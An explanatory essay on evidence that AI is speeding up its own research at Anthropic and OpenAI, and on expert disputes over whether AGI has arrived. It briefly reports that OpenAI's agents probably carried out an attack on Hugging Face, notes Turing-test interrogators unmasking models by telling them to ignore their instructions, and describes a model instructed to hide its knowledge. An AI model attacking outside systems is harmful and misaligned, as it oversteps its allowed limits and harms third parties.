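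Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17% of a large staff thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case in May and decided that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the survey's framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR had further doubts because its own experiments had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

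### Programmers who felt faster

METR ran the best-known of these experiments in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

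| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39% more time. Its size is therefore uncertain, but the programmers were almost certainly wrong to believe that AI had made them much faster. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Work may also feel quicker when it takes less effort.

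The programmers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to contribute. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026. METR therefore began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives times with AI that were about 18% shorter for programmers from the original trial and about 4% shorter for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect.

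METR thought these results probably understated the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. With AI, five take one hour and the other five still take four, so the average falls from four hours to two and a half. But if the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no benefit.

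The slowdown is therefore out of date as evidence about current models. But the gap between perceived and measured speed may well remain, because a better model doesn't help anyone know how long a task would have taken without it.

By October 2026, Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gains are not the same as the company's.

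Programmers in the 2025 trial thought they needed 80% of the usual time but needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size wouldn't explain a figure as high as 12, since dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves eight. METR nevertheless estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Bottlenecks could account for much of the rest. Researchers who write code 12 times faster still have to wait for training runs and share a limited supply of computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress rises with the fourth root of researchers' productivity. Researchers who were four times as productive would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and those who were 12 times as productive would make progress 1.9 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be 16 times as productive.

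### Anthropic's threshold for research speed

Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not on how productive people feel. AI could also reach the same level of concern by replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, but that would be harder.

Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It fits a trend to its models' scores and divides the recent slope by the earlier one. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

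| Date in 2026 | Assessment | Estimated acceleration | Was the threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 system card | | No |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Less than 2 | No |
| August | The same report, private version | Just below 2 | "Plausible" that the pace exceeded 2 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | No |
| November 5 | Outside assessment by METR | 1.9 | |
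| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 | No, but "uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | | Yes, because of expected progress |

Anthropic said in the Opus 5.5 card that the model was far from substituting for its researchers and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. Seven weeks later, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". He points out that the Mythos 5.2 card assesses a single model, so it doesn't contradict the prospectus. The policy applies if Anthropic observes the acceleration or expects it.

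Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold. When the company re-estimated the trend 100 times to see how much the result varied, 32 of the estimates showed at least a doubling. He argues that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling on that evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR also concluded from her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold.

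But the policy counts only acceleration caused by AI. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up. An acceleration of 1.9 means that progress was 90% faster than before, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. By this calculation, the total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. Only about three in 100 of Anthropic's estimates would have been that high. The 80% figure is very uncertain, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on it.

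Anthropic had faced the same question in April. It measured a marked acceleration in its models' progress with Mythos Preview but attributed the gains it could identify to human research. A developer's staff can therefore see its models improving unusually quickly and still disagree about whether the models themselves are causing the improvement.

A developer can't tell whether an acceleration is "sustained" until it sees how later models perform. Suppose an index normally rises by 12 points a year. If a model arrives in January six points ahead of the trend and progress then continues at 12 points a year, the index will have risen by 18 points by December, the same as if the pace had permanently increased by half. Anthropic had described its acceleration as a one-time jump until the Mythos 5.2 card, where it said that a change of slope fitted better.

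Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and that this could happen again.

The estimate also depends on which models and assumptions the analysts choose. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may not show how much the models have improved at deciding what to research.

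### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading work that reaches level 4 on Anthropic's automation scale, where people still supervise the work.

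The 26% share is a poor guide to how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did the work it leads instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower because the work Claude leads takes time.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit, for instance because it reads Claude's confident account of a session but can't see the conversation in which a researcher had the idea. A constant bias of this kind can't explain the increase. If the rater had always wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work, the February figure would have been at least 10%.

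The bias could have grown, though. In February, Claude may mostly have done small pieces of work that nobody would mistake for work led by Claude. By August, it may have been hard to say who was in charge in many long sessions. If such sessions made up 40% of the work and the rater wrongly counted half of them as led by Claude, the true share led by Claude would be 6%. Anthropic could check by having people rate a random sample of the work. A sample of 400 pieces would give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

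On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A short clarification would count the same as a complete change of approach.

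Longer tasks presumably need more help. Suppose an agent has a 45% chance of completing six hours' worth of work without help, and a three-day task consists of four such stretches. If the stretches are independent, only about 4% of three-day tasks will need no help. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an intern works under direction, but such an agent would be far from a researcher who can work alone.

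OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output. One agent running day and night for each researcher would already amount to three eight-hour workdays. An agent that spent the night repeating a failed experiment would count as much as one that made a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

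Records of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued that if programming takes up half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant programming could only double the amount of code. A larger increase would suggest that AI had sped up the other work too, or that researchers were producing code that needed less thought. One reader replied that a team can test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

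### What the original authors thought

Outside experts can judge finished research directly, which avoids relying on people's own sense of how fast they work. Kirgis and colleagues used this approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorised the results.

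The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Repeating the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. This fits OpenAI's report that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its research agents wrote. The agents were much better at carrying out experiments than at judging whether the experiments amounted to good research, and these appear to be separate abilities.

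Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The authors might also have favoured approaches like their own, as Go commentators did when they took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. Having referees compare the human and AI papers blind would have reduced that risk. Both models now have more capable successors, so the result is already a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. It is still a useful check on claims that developers make from usage records, because an agent can finish every assigned step and produce a paper that experts don't want.

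### Reasons to overstate and understate

Developers have a financial reason to exaggerate what their models can do. Anthropic was preparing to go public in November 2026, at a valuation outsiders estimated at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Investors would probably pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making this self-improvement the core of the business plan.

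OpenAI had set itself a public deadline of September 2026 for its research intern. It also defined what counted as a research intern and took the measurements itself, so it had a lot of discretion to decide that it had succeeded.

Developers also have reasons to understate their models' capabilities, because meeting a safety threshold can bring stricter safeguards and unwelcome attention from regulators. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than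 "less than two".

METR had examined an earlier version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research, so Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to keep it below the threshold. He has no direct evidence of a motive, and a model can lose some ability in later training for ordinary reasons. Whatever the cause, a developer that assesses only the model it is about to release can overlook a stronger one that its staff already use.

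Investors can sue if a company exaggerates its outlook or hides a known risk in its prospectus. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that it might discover new abilities only after deploying a model. Such warnings protect a company legally whether or not it thinks the risk is large, so they are weaker evidence of what its staff believe than they might seem.

These incentives don't fully cancel out. A company can tell customers that its model is extraordinary and tell regulators that it remains below a threshold, and both statements can be technically accurate if the threshold is vague enough. An outsider would need to see the underlying data to assess these claims.

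### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders also need to see the data soon. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack that had taken place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's work at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 was a separate project, but it gives some idea of what such evaluators could do. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and training, and it interviewed about 15 employees. If METR had not been able to include the unreleased models, the acceleration could have looked like a single jump.

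METR could also compare Anthropic's private and published writing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, months before Anthropic said so.

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive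 and could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but it depends on companies for free access to their models.

METR also remained uncertain despite its access. Its team members didn't all agree, and it said a true acceleration of 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised it. Its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

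Permanent evaluators could collect better evidence instead of only reviewing what the company already has. They could ask staff the same questions after every model and follow up on every answer, including the reassuring ones. They could also rate a random sample of work themselves to check the R&D Automation Index, and record the date each model became available to employees.

Developers could also run an experiment like METR's programmer trial by having randomly chosen research teams go without the newest model for a month. Referees who didn't know which teams had used it would then compare the results. Companies would be reluctant to slow down some of their best researchers, and METR's experience with programmers suggests that many researchers would refuse to take part.

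## Public claims and expert verdicts on whether the threshold has been passed

People outside the AI companies can rarely run such experiments, so they mostly rely on milestones, which are results that people agreed beforehand to treat as signs of human-level intelligence. AI systems have now reached several of these, and people kept arguing after each one.

### The Turing test

The oldest of these milestones is the test Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 of these games.

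| System | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they identified the real person, and so more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

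GPT-4.5 did this well on the Turing test only with a persona. Researchers instructed it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. It had to hide its knowledge because not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of being human. An AI far smarter than people would have to hide even more to pass, so the test can't identify such an AI.

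Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, not how intelligent. The most accurate interrogators were the few who said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, so tougher interrogators might have identified GPT-4.5 as the AI.

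### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The forecasting website Metaculus has a more detailed milestone. One of its questions asks forecasters when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general AI", which it defines as a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a word such as "it" refers to;
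- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that AI had met every condition except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single model to meet all the conditions, but this probably matters little, because later models can usually do what earlier ones could.

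The rule limiting how many SAT papers can be in the training data is a bigger obstacle. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which probably includes more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely disclose what is in it. A model could excel at the exam and still break the rule. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Metaculus's administrators expected the judges to ask questions like Winograd schemas, which would be harder than small talk.

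Metaculus still listed the question as open in late July 2026, and about 1,800 forecasters put the date at August 2028. Five weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which can finish the three-dimensional puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. A two-dimensional game from 1984 seems unlikely to hold such a model back for long. The forecasters may have been predicting when somebody would run the tests exactly as written, rather than when a model could pass them.

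### How ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people

Brockman cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as one of the results behind his talk of an "AGI era". The benchmark's games come without instructions and take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, where the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

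The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which depends on the number of moves. For each level a model completes:

score = (human baseline ÷ model's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of baseline moves to the model's moves penalises systems that find the solution by trying everything. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and credit for beating the baseline is capped.

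Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. Many games had six or more solvers. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among only the people who completed it.

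So an average person could score well below 100%. Suppose four of the ten finish a five-level game at the baseline pace, and the other six finish only the first two levels. Those two levels carry 20% of the marks, so the group averages 52%. On a benchmark made up of such games, even Astra's lower score of 62.7% would be higher than the average person's.

### Why Astra has two scores

The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Astra's scores in September depended mostly on how much of its reasoning it could keep between moves. Even the Standard harness lets it keep visible notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories to fit its context window.

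| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better on its lowest setting with the adapter than on its highest setting without it. The middle column has an odd-looking dip at low effort, perhaps because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off works things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

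The adapter gives a closer comparison with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move. But critics point out in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that rival developers can't use it. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

In March the foundation had said that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, because it was worried about software that people had built for these particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another, so the people who wrote the harness had supplied much of the skill. This objection applies less to OpenAI's adapter, which provides general-purpose memory management and contains no advice about puzzles. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

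With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not be proof. Every game in the benchmark has fixed rules and a definite goal, which much of life lacks. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, no single benchmark can settle whether AGI has arrived, and the sign of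 it would be repeated failure to design the next one. ARC Prize was already working on the benchmark's successor.

### What Brockman and Huang had said before

Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, according to R&D World. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, although its abilities would still be uneven.

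By September he thought Astra had passed the threshold, but OpenAI's own results don't clearly meet the standard he had described. On the kind of work he had mentioned, Astra fell well short of full marks, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step office workflows. People might fail some of these tasks too, so without a human baseline the scores don't prove him wrong.

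Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. He was then defining it as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If he was right in March, AGI already existed when he posted about Astra on September 6.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so Huang has a commercial interest in the answer. Forrester, a research firm, thought Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but reached a similar verdict using its own criteria of learning, collaboration and building tools. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* points out that Forrester's analysts admit Astra's learning lasts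 only for a session and its collaboration is unreliable.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence. One is the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Another is the coffee test, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

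The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI, Diario TI reports. This is largely because nobody has given Astra the tests. Even for Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The missing results don't mean Astra would fail, though it could hardly pass a coffee-making test on its own because it has no body.

The society also declines to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different internal model found it. That is the right way to judge a claim about Astra. The other model also counts when judging whether OpenAI has built anything smarter than people, but the two models' strengths can't be treated as if one system had them all.

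### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The comparison includes the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They bet on whether AI will manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027, though some accounts give the threshold as all ten.

Seven of the tasks are things that skilled people do at work or for pleasure:

- follow a new film, including when to laugh;
- answer questions about a new novel;
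- write short biographies without inventing facts;
- write legal briefs without inventing cases;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description;
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy discovery, each produced with little or no human help. A system that could do all seven ordinary tasks would still need to do at least one of these three, and hardly any human ever reaches that standard in any field.

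Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate, because he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion that quotes him. That looks harsh for two of the tasks, video games and proofs. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games, and Astra learned nearly all of them with fewer moves than people needed. AI models have also translated very long proofs into Lean. But the bet covers almost any video game and arbitrary proofs, and Bastounis and colleagues found that Astra's Lean code didn't always follow the written argument. The wording and deadline of the bet are fixed, but the outcome may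 depend on how strictly the judges read the wording.

### The exchange in *Nature*

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Their fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing-test study.) Daily Nous summarised their argument that we should judge machines by their behaviour, as we judge one another.

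Chen and colleagues think that people demand more of AI than of a person. Nobody is an expert in everything, and people make silly mistakes without losing their claim to general intelligence. An intelligent alien might think quite differently from us. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a wide range of abilities with reasonable depth in each, and don't require a system to be flawless, to resemble a human or to surpass the best experts. They see the Turing-test result as one piece of evidence among many, including success at expert-level mathematics and other subjects.

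Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that Chen and colleagues mistake good performance on tests for intelligence. Developers can train models on the tests or on something very similar, and a model that scores well this way may fail when conditions change slightly. They also argue that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds also succeeded with new photographs, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason like humans.

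Their best example is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same final ratings as the people. But people became less confident when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the models stayed confident. This is a real weakness, and a test that recorded only the final ratings would have missed it. The researchers still found it by observing behaviour, so the study supports better behavioural tests and doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

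Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is weak evidence about intelligence, because firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, however capable it is. The estimate also predates the models of 2026.

Their strongest demand was for flexibility in situations that a system hasn't met before. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to measure that flexibility. Astra's result, which came after they wrote, weakens their case but doesn't refute it, because a puzzle game is only one kind of unfamiliar situation.

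Enthusiasts and sceptics accuse each other of changing what AGI means, and both are probably right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say enthusiasts have lowered the standard to success on benchmarks, while Agüera y Arcas says sceptics have raised it to superintelligence.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks and checked it against several types of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on capability levels, psychological tests or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence of AI replacing workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the verdicts may have changed. Astra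 in particular has strengthened the case under definitions based on learning efficiency.

People who share the same facts can therefore disagree about AGI indefinitely. Agüera y Arcas and the AI researcher Joscha Bach both know that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Musser reports that Bach doesn't count today's models as truly intelligent because he thinks such a system would need to read far less than we do. Agüera y Arcas judges the models by the open-ended range of things they can do once trained.

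Other disputes are about what the models can do, and an experiment could settle them. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

| Question | Fact or definition? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra fail at things an eight-year-old can do? | Fact | A search by people trying to find such failures |
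| Would one such failure rule out AGI? | Definition | Agreement on how broad AGI has to be |
| Can it learn an unfamiliar office job as fast as a new employee? | Fact | A trial alongside new employees |
| Does AGI need a body? | Definition | Agreement on whether physical skills count |
| Does it become less confident when evidence is thin? | Fact | Tests that record confidence as well as answers |
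| Must it reason as people do? | Definition | Agreement on whether the method matters or only the results |

The factual questions are the useful ones for a developer. Someone deciding whether to let a model run an office needs to know how well it performs on an unfamiliar job, and knowing that it meets three of five definitions of AGI does not help them decide.

### Forecasting when experts will agree

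The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute left the judgment to the panel, so for the survey, AGI arrives when most of the panel agree that it exists. The definition requires AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

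The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%.

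The survey measures when experts expect most of an expert panel to be convinced that AGI exists. If 49 of 100 panellists already accept this and two more change their minds, AGI would count as having arrived even though no AI system had changed. The date will fall after AI gains the ability if experts are slow to accept the evidence, and could fall before it if a persuasive demonstration misleads them. The requirement to excel in *every* such occupation makes the date later still, since AI must meet the standard even in its weakest occupation.

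The panel answered before Astra came out. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Question wording alone can shift such forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds of the full automation of *labour* by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people interpreted the questions.

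### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had to take the definition of AGI seriously because money depended on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use only its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached.

OpenAI's board had an interest in whether AGI had been reached, because by declaring it the board could have withheld the company's most valuable technology from its largest investor, Microsoft. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they are a poor substitute because they also depend on how many customers a system has and whether OpenAI charges for it. A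 mediocre system with a billion customers might therefore qualify.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

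The panel would have been unusual in having both a duty to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI and the authority for its verdict to take effect. Its members would have had to choose a definition, see the internal evidence and explain their verdict to two companies with opposite interests. But OpenAI never made a declaration for the panel to verify. In April 2026 the companies replaced the arrangement with fixed terms, under which the revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of technical progress.

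So Brockman's announcement of the "AGI era" five months later had no contractual effect. That removed one reason to doubt his sincerity, but it also meant that nobody had the job of checking whether he was right.

### Altman's comparison with the best scientists

Altman soon made a bolder claim, without using the term AGI. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November, he said that AI had mostly not been as smart as our best scientists at the start of the year but was now mostly smarter. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports that he also thought AI could do white-collar work, but insisted that people must stay in control of the future.

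Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* notes that Altman offered no concrete evidence for his claim that AI is already smarter than the best scientists, and that critics mocked OpenAI the year before for saying GPT-5 had PhD-level intelligence. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, discusses the new claim in the context of the controversy over OpenAI's mathematical results.

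A lot depends on what "mostly" means. Suppose ten leading scientists, each from a different field, answer questions in all ten fields, and an AI system comes second to the specialist in every one. It wins 90 of the 100 comparisons, so it is mostly smarter than the best scientists, but it loses to each of them in their own field.

In mathematics and parts of computer science, Altman's claim may hold even when AI is compared with specialists. OpenAI's models appear to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logical problems must take to solve. Researchers had built many other results on it. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that nobody had yet reviewed or independently verified the work. Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen called the discovery "fantastic" and said that AI results now wipe out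 ongoing research projects every week or two.

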